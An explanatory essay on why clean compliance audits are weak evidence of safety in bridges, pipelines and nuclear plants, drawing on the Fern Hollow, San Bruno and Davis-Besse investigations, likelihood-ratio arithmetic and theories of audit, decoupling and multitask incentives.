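# The limits of compliance audits as evidence of safety in regulated infrastructure

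## What a compliance audit checks and what a clean result can show

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation followed the rules and procedures that apply to it. Governments use such audits to oversee bridges, pipelines, power stations and mines. A clean result, meaning a report of full or nearly full compliance, does not guarantee that the structures themselves are safe. In each of the four review years up to March 2021, federal reviewers rated Pennsylvania's bridge inspection programme compliant or substantially compliant on all 23 of their measures. On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh, which inspectors had examined every year since 2014, fell about 100 feet into a park while a bus and four cars were on it. *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United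 States, attributes the collapse to severe corrosion of the bridge's legs. Inspectors had been reporting holes in those legs since at least 2005.

### Four layers between a hazard and an audit report

A drain in the deck of a road bridge carries rain and melted snow away from the steel underneath. The Fern Hollow Bridge stood on uncoated weathering steel, an alloy that protects itself with a dense layer of rust, called a patina, as long as it dries out between wettings. When debris blocks a drain, water and road salt run onto the steel and keep it wet, so the patina does not form and the metal thins. This physical condition is what brings a bridge down. Inspectors examine the bridge, a programme organises the inspections, and an audit checks the programme. Each relies mostly on information from the level below, and some of that information is lost every time.

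An inspector directly examines the thing that could fail, but ordinarily on only one day every 24 months, and does not see what happens in between. Loose rust covers the remaining metal, so an inspector who doesn't clean the surface before measuring can get a wrong figure. The NTSB found that the Fern Hollow inspectors had not cleaned off the corrosion before measuring. American inspectors also convert their observations into ratings for the main parts of a bridge, from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Fern Hollow's superstructure, which included the legs, was rated 4 ("poor") from 2011 to 2021, so the rating alone did not show that the holes inspectors recorded in the legs had grown from about 3 inches to 12 by 12 inches.

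The programme sets the schedule, hires or approves the inspectors and keeps their reports. Its managers mostly see documents. In Pennsylvania, inspectors gave each recommended repair a priority code from 0 (critical) to 5 (routine), and clearing debris at Fern Hollow was coded 5. The state's standard reports followed up only codes 0 and 1. Codes 2 to 5 went into a tracking system, so inspectors could repeatedly ask for a drain to be cleared without the request reaching the list that managers used for urgent work. The programme also checked its inspectors by sending a second team to about 220 of the state's estimated 30,000 to 32,000 bridges each year, a rate at which covering them all would take roughly 140 years.

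The audit is the check furthest removed from the bridge itself. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which oversees American road bridges, reviews every state each year against the federal National Bridge Inspection Standards. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards Review Process* (2014) describes the 23 measures that reviewers used in the years before the collapse. They cover how the state organises its programme, staff qualifications, inspection intervals, inspection procedures and data quality. None covers whether a city cleans its drains, because the standards govern inspection, not routine maintenance.

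The thoroughness of federal reviews varies from year to year. Under FHWA's current manual, *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026), reviewers may assess most measures at a minimum level, relying on past assessments and what they already know of the programme. They generally keep the previous rating unless they learn something that changes it. Only two measures require visits to bridges every year. Each measure gets a fuller review at least once in five years, often with a random sample that allows a 15% margin of error at 80% confidence. The usual sample-size formula for a proportion then gives 19 bridges (1.28² × 0.25 ÷ 0.15², rounded up), which is also the number that federal reviewers sampled in Pennsylvania in the review year in which the bridge fell.

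A sample of 19 bridges is enough to estimate roughly how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a state's inspectors had botched the inspections of 5% of its bridges, a random sample of 19 would include none of those bridges about 38% of the time. Pennsylvania has 23,257 bridges in the national inventory, so the chance that such a sample would include any particular one is less than one in a thousand.

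Each measure receives a single overall rating: compliant, substantially compliant, noncompliant, or conditionally compliant, which means the state is following an approved plan to correct a failure. For outside readers, the FHWA combines "compliant" and "substantially compliant" into "satisfactory".

### Existence, adherence and effectiveness

An auditor who did examine the drain could ask whether the city has a cleaning schedule (existence), whether its crews kept to the schedule (adherence), and whether the water now stays off the steel (effectiveness). A yes to one question does not establish a yes to another. A city can have a schedule that nobody follows, or its crews can clean the drain every April and October as scheduled, even though the leaves that block it fall in November.

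Existence, adherence and effectiveness also require different evidence. A copy of the schedule shows that it exists, and work orders and invoices help show whether it was followed. Someone has to stand under the bridge in the rain to see whether it works. Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" to mean that a safeguard works in practice and does not merely exist on paper.

The NTSB found that Pittsburgh had no preventive schedule for cleaning the bridge's drainage. The city would have failed an audit that checked only whether such a schedule existed, if any auditor had been looking at maintenance.

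As auditors define it, compliance auditing is mostly about existence and adherence. INTOSAI's *Compliance Audit Principles* (2019), the international guide for national audit offices, describes it as an independent assessment of whether a subject complies with the "authorities" that govern it, meaning laws, regulations, codes and agreed terms. Effectiveness belongs to a separate discipline, performance auditing, although an auditor may combine the two. The boundary depends on how the standard (the written requirements against which the auditor judges) is worded. A city can follow a rule to clean the drain twice a year and still have wet steel. If the rule is instead to keep water off the steel, checking adherence means checking effectiveness, and the auditor has to find out whether the steel stays dry when it rains.

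Auditors openly state that a clean result has limits even as evidence of compliance. INTOSAI distinguishes two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means that, in the auditor's opinion, the subject complies in all material respects. Limited assurance means only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that it doesn't comply. INTOSAI says that no audit can give absolute assurance, and most compliance audits rely on samples.

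*Process Safety Auditing*, which Gill presented for Sinclair Oil, describes the gap between adherence and effectiveness in plants that handle dangerous chemicals, where American rules require a compliance audit at least every three years. Auditors there typically confirm that the hazard study took place on time, that the shutdown systems were tested on schedule and that the training records are complete. They do not typically follow one accident scenario from the hazard study, through the safeguards, to the operators who would have to act on it. Gill argues that such audits rely on the assumption that correct inputs will deliver safety, and that this assumption may be wrong. A drain can likewise go uncleaned even though the inspector reported the blockage on time, the state filed the report on time and the city holds a valid maintenance contract.

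The FHWA has been more confident. When North Dakota objected that the reviews put the measures ahead of the programme's effectiveness, FHWA replied that compliance with every part of the standards would reflect a highly effective inspection programme. Several states also asked whether the effort was making bridges safer. The agency answered that the review "merely verifies" whether states meet minimum requirements, and that those requirements exist to ensure safety. That position is reasonable if the standards are complete and the reviewers measure adherence accurately. But even the best inspection programme can only identify what is wrong with a bridge, and the owner still has to make the repairs.

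### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For a clean audit result, the ratio is the probability that a safe system gets one divided by the probability that an unsafe system does. Multiplying the odds of safety before the audit by this ratio gives the odds after a clean result. If the ratio is 1, safe and unsafe systems get clean results equally often, so a clean result should not change anyone's estimate of the system's safety.

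Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 bridges are each audited and that bad drainage is corroding the steel dangerously on 500 of them (5%). The other 9,500 are safe. If 95% of the safe bridges and 80% of the unsafe ones pass, then 9,025 safe bridges and 400 unsafe ones get a clean result. About 4.2% of the 9,425 bridges that pass are therefore unsafe, compared with 5% of all the bridges audited. A clean result is only about 1.2 times as likely for a safe bridge as for an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80), so it is very weak evidence that a bridge is safe.

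If only 10% of the unsafe bridges pass and everything else stays the same, the 9,075 bridges with clean results include 50 unsafe ones, about 0.6%. The ratio is then 9.5.

| Invented audit | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Share of all bridges that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass | Unsafe share of those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: 80% of unsafe bridges pass | 1.2 | 94% | 4.2% | 17% |
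| Strict: 10% of unsafe bridges pass | 9.5 | 91% | 0.6% | 49% |

How much a clean result shows depends mostly on how many unsafe systems pass. Even if the lenient audit passed every safe bridge, the ratio would rise only to 1.25. Yet the overall pass rates of the two audits are 94% and 91%, so a reader who knows only that more than nine in ten bridges passed cannot tell which audit produced the figure. The reader would need some independent knowledge of which bridges are unsafe, and an ordinary audit report does not contain that. Unsafe systems may pass for many reasons, from a standard that leaves out the hazard to an auditor who sees only paperwork.

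The last column shows that a failure in the lenient audit raises the chance of danger from 5% to 17%, a much larger change than a pass produces. A finding (a deficiency that an inspector or auditor records) can therefore be worth acting on even when a pass from the same audit is very weak evidence of safety.

Several clean years in a row may add little or nothing to the first clean result, because an unsafe bridge may well pass each year for the same reason. Where reviewers carry an earlier rating forward, as FHWA allows at the minimum level, the new result is partly a copy of the old one. If each year's audit were instead an independent test, four clean results from the lenient audit would multiply to a ratio of about 2 and bring the chance of danger down to 2.6%.

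A likelihood ratio also applies to one specific claim. A clean federal review could be strong evidence that a state's inspectors arrived on time and had the right qualifications, because reviewers would probably have caught a state that fell short. The same review can be weak evidence that the drains are clear. Much of the confusion over clean results comes from applying the first claim's ratio to the second.

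### What compliance audits are for

Congress called for national bridge inspection standards in 1968. According to FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023), their primary purpose is to locate and evaluate deficiencies to keep the travelling public safe. Compliance reviews serve that purpose indirectly, and some of what they provide would be hard to get any other way.

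Compliance audits help enforce minimum standards. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards (NBIS)* sets "national minimum standards" for inspecting and evaluating highway bridges, and annual reviews have found states that fell short of them. In 2014, FHWA listed problems that included overdue inspections, unqualified team leaders and critical findings that nobody was addressing. These failures are basic, since nobody will report a blocked drain if no inspector visits the bridge. A file review is a good way to find many of them.

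Common rules also make states comparable. In the U.S. Code's *National bridge and tunnel inventory and inspection standards*, Congress requires standards that ensure uniform inspections and evaluations. The FHWA searched the national data for 2016 and found 120 bridges in Mississippi that were open to traffic although a main part of the structure was rated 2, "critical". Reviewers visited six, and four of those had to close or needed repairs to stay open. The review widened and, according to NTSB, ended with the closure of 378 bridges. This search was possible because of the same coarse codes that had reduced ten years of decay at Fern Hollow to one number.

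Compliance audits also help with enforcement, because it is easier to establish that an inspection is overdue than to settle whether a bridge is safe, which engineers can dispute. Under the U.S. Code, a state that fails a review has 45 days to fix the problem or draw up a corrective action plan. If it does neither by the following August, it must set aside part of its federal highway money to correct the failure. The state is also responsible for the inspection of city-owned bridges. INTOSAI gives accountability as a main purpose of compliance auditing in general. Auditors report departures from the rules so that somebody corrects them and those responsible answer for them. A state's power over cities can be limited, however. Pennsylvania could close a city's bridge or lower its weight limit, but it had no other means of forcing the city to maintain it.

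The prospect of a review is meant to deter neglect, but a penalty in a statute does not prove that it does. The public comments on the review guidance that FHWA proposed in June 2013 offer slight evidence of deterrence. An engineer complained that he had once been free to inspect bridges at any time from May to October and now had to keep to a strict interval. FHWA answered that the interval had not changed and that his complaint showed why the reviews were necessary. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns the timing of inspections rather than the condition of the bridges.

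South Dakota estimated that inspection costs for its local governments would rise by about 44% and warned that less money would remain for preserving and replacing bridges. The FHWA replied that the requirements dated from 2004, so a state that had been complying should see no increase. Both may be right, since local governments that had fallen behind would have had to pay to catch up. The money a county spends on inspections is also unavailable for maintenance, such as cleaning drains.

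## Theories of why high compliance can coexist with high risk

A county that moves money from cleaning drains to inspecting bridges could improve its audit results while its bridges deteriorate. Economists have modeled this kind of shift. Accounting scholars, sociologists and safety researchers offer other explanations for the same pattern: auditors may check the paperwork rather than the work itself, crews may not do what the documents describe, or the rules may omit the hazard. These explanations call for different remedies, since better auditors would not reduce a hazard that the rules omit.

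### Auditing the controls instead of the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial audits. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more assurance from audits than auditors could deliver.

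Auditors cannot check everything an organisation does and often lack the expertise to judge it, so they take samples, consult specialists and, above all, rely on the organisation's own system of controls. If the controls look sound, they infer that the work is sound. The organisation learns what auditors can check and produces more of it by writing procedures, appointing people to sign forms and keeping the forms. Power describes this as making performance auditable.

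Suppose a road department introduces a form on which a foreman confirms that a drain is clear. A manager reviews the forms every month, and an auditor verifies that the manager did so. All three may be honest and careful, but only the foreman has been near the drain. If he signs the form from his truck without looking at the drain, neither the manager nor the auditor will find a problem.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his book. It concentrated on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable" (to choose cases because they showed the effect), and it had no theory of how the effects persist and change. The sampling problem matters most here, because a collection of audits that went wrong cannot show how often audits go wrong. After the book, Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*,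 modelled how audit trails spread inside organisations and concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even add to it. This later version of the theory allows for audits of controls that work well.

Independent engineers could test the original worry by examining the structures directly. If the sites with the best-rated controls were consistently in the best physical condition, checking controls would be a good substitute for checking the work, and Power's explanation would be much weaker.

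### Formal structure without matching practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt certain departments, programmes and written procedures to appear legitimate, because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper. The usual explanation had been that these structures coordinate work, but Meyer and Rowan argued that legitimacy brings money and improves the odds of survival whether or not the structures help with the work. They noted that as safety and pollution became public issues, organisations added related professions and programmes.

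The adopted structures may then conflict with one another or get in the way of the job. An organisation could refuse them or openly admit that they do not fit, but either would cost it legitimacy. It could also enforce them strictly, but in Meyer and Rowan's words this "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". The stable solution, which they call decoupling, is to keep the formal structure and let daily work vary with practical needs.

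Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations manage the difference between their formal structure and their actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. Goals shift from results to categories, so that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Data on results become hard to find. Inspection becomes ceremonial, because a searching inspection could expose the difference between the structure and the work. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable than inspecting and controlling.

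None of this requires fraud. People in the organisation assume their colleagues are acting in good faith, and many work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. A crew that ignores a badly timed cleaning schedule and clears the drain whenever leaves pile up may keep the steel drier than a crew that follows the schedule. A difference between procedure and practice is therefore not dangerous in itself, but it means that an audit of the procedure reveals little about the practice.

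The theory also implies that decoupling should be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the result. Customers and governments can inspect every car that a manufacturer sells, so car makers have to keep their formal structures fairly close to their actual work. Nobody can inspect a high school graduate in the same way, so schools can survive on certification. Bridges fall somewhere in between, because anyone can see that a bridge is standing but few people can judge how much strength it has left. If researchers found that written procedures and actual practice differed just as much where outsiders can easily judge the result as where they cannot, that would be strong evidence against Meyer and Rowan's account of the cause.

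### Rewards that draw effort to the measured task

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned that worry into a general economic model of a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work.

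In its simplest form, an employee spends *t*₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ hours on one that the employer cannot. The employer sees a score, *x* = *t*₁ + *e*, where *e* is random error, and pays a wage of *αx* + *β*. Here *β* is a fixed amount and *α* is a bonus for each point of the score. Working has a personal cost, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends only on total hours. The employee chooses hours to maximise expected pay minus this cost:

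*αt*₁ + *β* − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

(The full model also subtracts an allowance for risk, which does not affect how the employee divides the hours.)

An extra hour is equally burdensome to the employee on either task, but it earns *α* on the measured task and nothing on the other. With any positive bonus, the employee therefore spends every hour on the measured task, and *t*₂ falls to zero. With no bonus, the employee does not care how the hours are divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, so the employer only has to ask for a sensible split.

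In an invented example, a bridge engineer will happily work 40 hours a week, and working *T* hours has a personal cost of (*T* − 40)²/2 dollars. The engineer spends *t*₁ hours on a measured task, documenting inspections, and *t*₂ hours on an unmeasured one, finding and repairing corrosion. The city needs both, so the value of the week's work is √(*t*₁*t*₂), which is zero if either task goes undone. A bonus of $10 for each hour of documentation leads the engineer to work 50 hours, the point at which one more hour costs $10.

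| | Fixed wage | $10 bonus per documented hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of documentation (*t*₁) | 20 | 50 |
| Hours of repair (*t*₂) | 20 | 0 |
| Expected score | 20 | 50 |
| Value to the city | 20 | 0 |

The engineer works longer and the score more than doubles, yet the city gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employee does not mind risk. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common: a homeowner cannot easily measure care and attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time.

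The complete collapse of repair work depends on the assumption that the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the employee's time. In a more general version, when the score contains no error and the employee still does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more hour of the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder an extra hour on one task makes an extra hour on the other, and *C*₂₂ measures how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the employee does more of it. If *B*₁ is $10, *B*₂ is $8 and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is $6. If the ratio is −0.5, because doing one task makes the other easier, the best bonus rises to $14. For example, an engineer who has to climb up to a bearing to photograph it for the file is well placed to notice a crack, so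 rewarding documentation would also produce more safety work.

The paper is about employment and contracts, so applying it to regulation requires an analogy. A regulator that withholds money after a failed audit creates a similar reward for passing, and a county has to divide its budget among tasks much as an employee divides hours. South Dakota's warning that inspection costs would leave less for preserving bridges fits the model. The argument depends on whether documentation competes with safety work or supports it. If maintenance that the audit doesn't measure held steady or increased after a regulator raised the penalty for failing, the competing-tasks version would be wrong for that industry.

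Besides weaker rewards, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. If a department's compliance staff and repair crews had separate budgets, it would be harder for one to crowd out the other.

### Hazards that the standard leaves out

High compliance can accompany high risk even when everyone is diligent and nobody responds to perverse incentives. Legislators and engineers often write safety rules after something has failed. Congress called for the bridge inspection standards only after the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. Such rules are good at preventing the same failure from happening again, but a new material, design or use can fail in a way that nobody has recorded, and an auditor who works through the standard has no reason to look for it.

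Rule-writers also have to cover thousands of different sites with the same rules. Meyer and Rowan observe that institutional rules are very general, while technical work depends on specific and possibly unique conditions. Their examples include a conventional medical treatment that makes little sense for a particular patient. Similarly, cleaning drains twice a year may be enough on an open motorway but not on a bridge in a wooded park.

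An incomplete standard limits how much a clean audit result can show about safety. In the earlier example of 10,000 invented bridges, 500 were unsafe. If half of those were unsafe only because of hazards the standard does not cover, even auditors who never made a mistake would pass 250 of them along with all 9,500 safe bridges. About 2.6% of the bridges with clean results would then be unsafe, compared with 5% of all bridges, and a clean result would be only twice as likely for a safe bridge as for an unsafe one. In general, if a share *q* of unsafe systems are unsafe only because of hazards outside the standard, and those systems pass as often as safe ones do, the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot exceed 1/*q*. Larger samples and more frequent audits cannot raise that limit. The value of *q* has to be measured for a real standard and will differ between industries.

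A standard written around results, such as keeping water off the steel, can cover causes nobody foresaw, but it gives auditors more discretion.

The theory that standards are incomplete is easier to test than the others. If investigators kept finding that someone had broken a rule covering the hazard, incomplete standards would account for few accidents.

### Activity that demonstrates safety

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish two things that organisations often treat as one. "Safety work" is the set of activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as risk assessments, safety meetings and audits. The "safety of work" is an outcome, the prevention of injury.

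Safety is extremely difficult to measure or demonstrate. A plant without a serious accident for ten years may be safe or lucky. Yet its managers have to convince regulators, customers and the public that they are doing enough, or they cannot stay in business. They can easily show that meetings took place and that staff completed risk assessments, so evidence of activity replaces evidence of safety. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance rather than behaviour directed at a goal. In their view, it may still prevent injuries, and even where it doesn't, it may help an organisation make sense of an uncertain world.

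*Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, describes a scheme that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets up and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the working environment. The post rejects the scheme because it sees safety as helping people to tackle risk, which none of the four kinds captures. The scheme is still useful for thinking about audits. Clearing a drain is physical safety work, writing a drainage policy is administrative, and showing that policy to a federal reviewer is demonstrated. An auditor in an office can confirm that the policy exists but can't see whether the drain is clear.

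Some observational evidence supports the distinction. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that physical safety work was organisationally difficult for them. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. However, two of the three researchers had developed the theory, and a description of how people spend their time does not show whether fewer people got hurt.

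Rae and Provan have themselves pointed out the shortage of direct evidence. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), they and their colleagues say that safety science is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. At a session recorded in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, published by Comcare, an Australian workplace safety regulator, the organisers asked what evidence regulators rely on when they try to influence frontline work through management systems.

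Under Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, we would expect a safety procedure that exists on paper and that crews quietly ignore, whereas Rae and Provan's theory allows for a procedure that everyone follows, on time and in good faith, without any effect on injuries. Because Rae and Provan also accept that safety work sometimes prevents injuries, hardly any single observation could refute their theory. A fair test would examine one activity at a time. If some sites dropped a weekly safety meeting, comparable sites kept it, and injuries rose only at the sites that dropped it, the meeting had been helping to prevent injuries as well as demonstrating safety.

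### The case for rules

Defenders of detailed rules can accept much of this and still ask what would replace them. If expert judgement does, engineers will dispute it more often than whether an inspection is overdue. With a definite rule, owners know in advance what they must do and can contest a decision that departs from it. Regulators can treat similar sites alike, and outsiders can check whether they did. Inspectors with broad discretion may be strict with one owner and lenient with another for reasons that nobody can examine.

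The economics of multiple tasks partly supports the use of rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that constraints can substitute for rewards, and that employers use them extensively when performance is hard to assess. They give the example of limiting private business during working hours. By analogy, a regulator that cannot measure a chemical plant's safety can still forbid the operator to run it with an alarm switched off.

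Discretion also makes regulatory capture easier, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An inspector depends on a company's engineers for information, meets them year after year and may hope to work for the company one day. An auditor paid by the company has an even clearer motive to be lenient. A lenient inspector can nearly always defend a pass if the standard requires "adequate" maintenance. But if it requires a valve test every 12 months, the inspector would have to overlook a missing test or accept a false record, which others could more easily discover.

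Defenders of compliance audits argue most directly that many dangerous situations involve plain rule-breaking. The review that ended with 378 bridges closed in Mississippi needed only reviewers who followed up the existing ratings, not a better theory of bridges. On this view, an audit that reports high compliance despite obvious breaches was done badly, and the remedy is to audit competently.

Practitioners broadly share this confidence. In a survey described in *Internal auditing of process safety*, published by the risk consultancy Risktec, a sizeable majority of respondents believed that audits offered more than supported self-assessment. They thought that auditors' probing uncovered major hazards the site had not known about. Respondents were more divided over whether immediate, tangible hazards crowded out hidden ones with several causes. The survey recorded opinions and did not count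 the hazards that auditors found or missed.

HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, makes a larger claim in *Culture follows structure*. It attributes "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail to formal safety management systems that regulators made compulsory. Those industries also changed their equipment and training over the same decades, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the formal systems. The systems HSSIB recommends also include checks that controls are working, so the example supports making formal systems compulsory but not relying on audits that check only adherence.

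The defence most weakens the explanation that standards are incomplete, because a standard already covers an accident caused by a breach of one of its rules. It also weakens the strong versions of Power's theory and of Rae and Provan's, because an auditor can find real danger in a file when a rule requires a physical precaution and the records show that someone skipped it.

The theory of decoupling still largely holds, since Meyer and Rowan would expect to find broken rules behind a clean audit. Calling for a competent audit does not explain why the organisation and its auditors had settled for a poor one. But if auditors regularly find such breaches, the claim that inspection is ceremonial is wrong. The multitask model is almost unaffected. Clearer rules make the measured task easier to score, which may draw even more effort towards it, unless the rules cover most of the work that matters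 or following them makes the rest easier.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a storage tank at a chemical plant bursts a month after the plant passes an audit. The theories differ on what investigators would find and on how to make audit results better reflect the condition of the tanks.

| Explanation | What investigators should find | What should bring audit results closer to the tanks' condition |
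|---|---|---|
| Auditing the controls (Power) | Sound records of the control system, and no auditor who had examined a tank | Auditors examine some of the tanks themselves |
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | A written procedure that crews did not follow, and managers and outsiders who did not ask | Outsiders get an easy way to judge the tanks' condition |
| Measured and unmeasured tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Better documentation and less unmeasured maintenance after the stakes of the audit rose | Lower stakes, or separate staff and money for maintenance |
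| Incomplete standards | Crews who followed every rule, and no rule that covered the cause | A revised standard |
| Safety work (Rae and Provan) | Genuine safety activity that left the tank as it was | More effort on physical changes |
| Plain rule-breaking (the defence of rules) | A breach that a competent auditor could have seen | More thorough audits against the same standard |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same tank. For example, a crew may skip a procedure because the plant has moved its best people to documentation, and the standard may also be incomplete. Investigators can usually tell incomplete standards from decoupling by establishing whether a rule covered the cause and whether the crew followed it. A shift of effort is harder to detect because investigators need maintenance records from before and after the stakes changed.

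Experiments can distinguish between other pairs of theories. If researchers change how auditors are chosen or supervised but leave the standard alone, and the auditors then report many more breaches, the standard already covered those breaches. Accident investigations have a further limitation, the same one critics found in Power's book. Investigators study the tanks that burst, so their reports can show how a dangerous tank came to have a clean audit, but not how often this happens.

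## Accident investigations in pipelines, nuclear power and mining

Engineers certified a mining dam at Brumadinho, in Brazil, as stable four months before it collapsed and killed 270 people. California's pipeline regulator received federal scores in the mid to high 90s in the years before a gas pipeline exploded in a suburb. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regarded the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a good performer while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor. Official investigators have reconstructed much of what auditors and regulators looked at in the two American cases, but the parties in the Brazilian case are still arguing about it in court.

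### San Bruno: a pipe recorded as seamless

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline 30 inches in diameter burst in a residential part of San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. The rupture left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 3,000-pound length of pipe 100 feet. The gas caught fire and destroyed 38 homes, and eight people died. Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), a private utility, owned and operated the line.

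The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the US transport secretary based on the board's investigation, traces the rupture to 1956, when PG&E relocated part of the line and installed a poorly welded section of pipe with a visible flaw in its lengthwise seam. The flaw grew until the pipe split open under a rise in pressure that followed badly planned electrical work at a terminal.

PG&E's database listed this stretch of the line as seamless pipe until the accident. Just after the explosion, the company told investigators that a seamless pipe had failed, although the split seam was visible in the wreckage. According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report*, PG&E's inaccurate record-keeping had already contributed to a gas leak in San Francisco in 1981.

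The entry mattered because federal rules require each operator to run an "integrity management" programme, in which it collects data on every segment of pipe, identifies what could make it fail, ranks the segments by risk and chooses tests to match. An operator that believes a pipe is seamless has little reason to test for seam defects. It can then follow every later step of the procedure exactly and still choose the wrong test, or none. The NTSB found that PG&E had overlooked manufacturing defects as a threat and had not assessed them.

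The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, audited this programme in 2005 and 2010. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), its federal counterpart, helped with the first audit and wrote the inspection protocol for the second. Almost none of the problems the NTSB later identified appeared in either audit.

PHMSA's protocol did not formally require inspectors to check whether the operator's database was complete and accurate. The closest item was to verify that the operator had checked its own data. The state's auditors went somewhat further. A CPUC engineer testified that they had spot-checked entries at random and confirmed that PG&E used suitably cautious values wherever it lacked information. But checking how an operator fills gaps does little to reveal an entry that is definite and wrong. To catch the error, an auditor had to compare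 the entry with another source, such as construction records from 1956 or the pipe itself. The NTSB, however, argues that the faults in the database should have been "readily apparent" to the inspectors.

A pressure test can reveal a weak seam even when the operator's records are wrong. The operator fills the pipe, usually with water, and raises the pressure above the level at which gas will later flow, which makes a weak seam leak or burst. The NTSB concluded that such a test would probably have detected the defects in the San Bruno pipe. But state and federal regulators had exempted existing pipelines from the testing requirement, so auditors could not have recorded the missing test as a violation, although more diligent ones could have found the bad data.

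The 2005 audit did produce one relevant finding, that PG&E lacked the process federal rules required for evaluating automatic or remote-controlled shutoff valves. PG&E's corrective action was a June 2006 memorandum concluding that such valves would do little for safety. The NTSB considers that analysis flawed and says the CPUC apparently never evaluated it. When the pipe burst four years later, the line had neither type of valve, and the NTSB lists their absence among the reasons the accident was so severe.

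PHMSA audited the CPUC's pipeline safety programme and gave it scores in the mid to high 90s, which the NTSB called "superior, if not outstanding". But a review panel that reported to the CPUC after the explosion concluded that the agency "did not have the resources" to monitor PG&E's integrity management adequately (quoted in CCSF, 2011, a filing by the City and County of San Francisco). The high scores therefore gave little indication of whether the regulator could detect problems at the companies it oversaw.

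The San Bruno evidence supports the case for detailed rules but also shows how they can fail. Integrity management is a performance-based system, in which the regulator sets broad goals and the operator decides how to meet them. State and federal officials told the NTSB that such rules are hard to audit, because an inspector has to judge whether an operator's technical reasoning is good enough instead of checking it against a fixed requirement. The most promising check was also a definite rule, a simple requirement to physically test the pipe. However, a definite rule that exempted old pipes did not cover the pipe that failed.

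The NTSB wanted operators and regulators to measure results, such as incidents per mile of pipe, minutes taken to respond to a leak, or the number of wrong database entries corrected. It did not ask for a return to fixed rules. Some of the proposed measures would be hard to manipulate. The count of corrected entries is more doubtful, since a company could raise it by fixing hundreds of trivial errors and leaving the important ones, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict if the regulator rewarded the total. The NTSB also recommended that the transport secretary audit PHMSA, which would add a fourth organisation to the chain from PG&E through the CPUC to PHMSA.

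### Davis-Besse: acid under the deposits

The water that cools a pressurised-water reactor contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and so helps operators control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the vessel head, is made of thick carbon steel, and metal nozzles for the control rods pass through it. If a nozzle cracks, coolant can seep out onto the head. The water boils away and leaves the acid behind, and hot, wet, concentrated boric acid corrodes carbon steel quickly.

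On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the reactor vessel head by chance. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives its area as roughly 20 to 30 square inches. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel to a thin inner liner of stainless steel. The liner was designed to resist corrosion, not to contain pressure, but it had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor's coolant. It did not fail, and there was no accident.

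According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the nuclear industry had examined this danger nine years earlier, in 1993, when it considered whether a cracked nozzle could leak unnoticed for long enough to waste away the head. It concluded that this was unlikely because someone would detect the leak before the damage became serious, and the NRC agreed. The safety of the head therefore depended on how well each plant looked for leaks. A plant that looked badly would report no nozzle leaks, and the lack of reports would seem to confirm that the risk was low.

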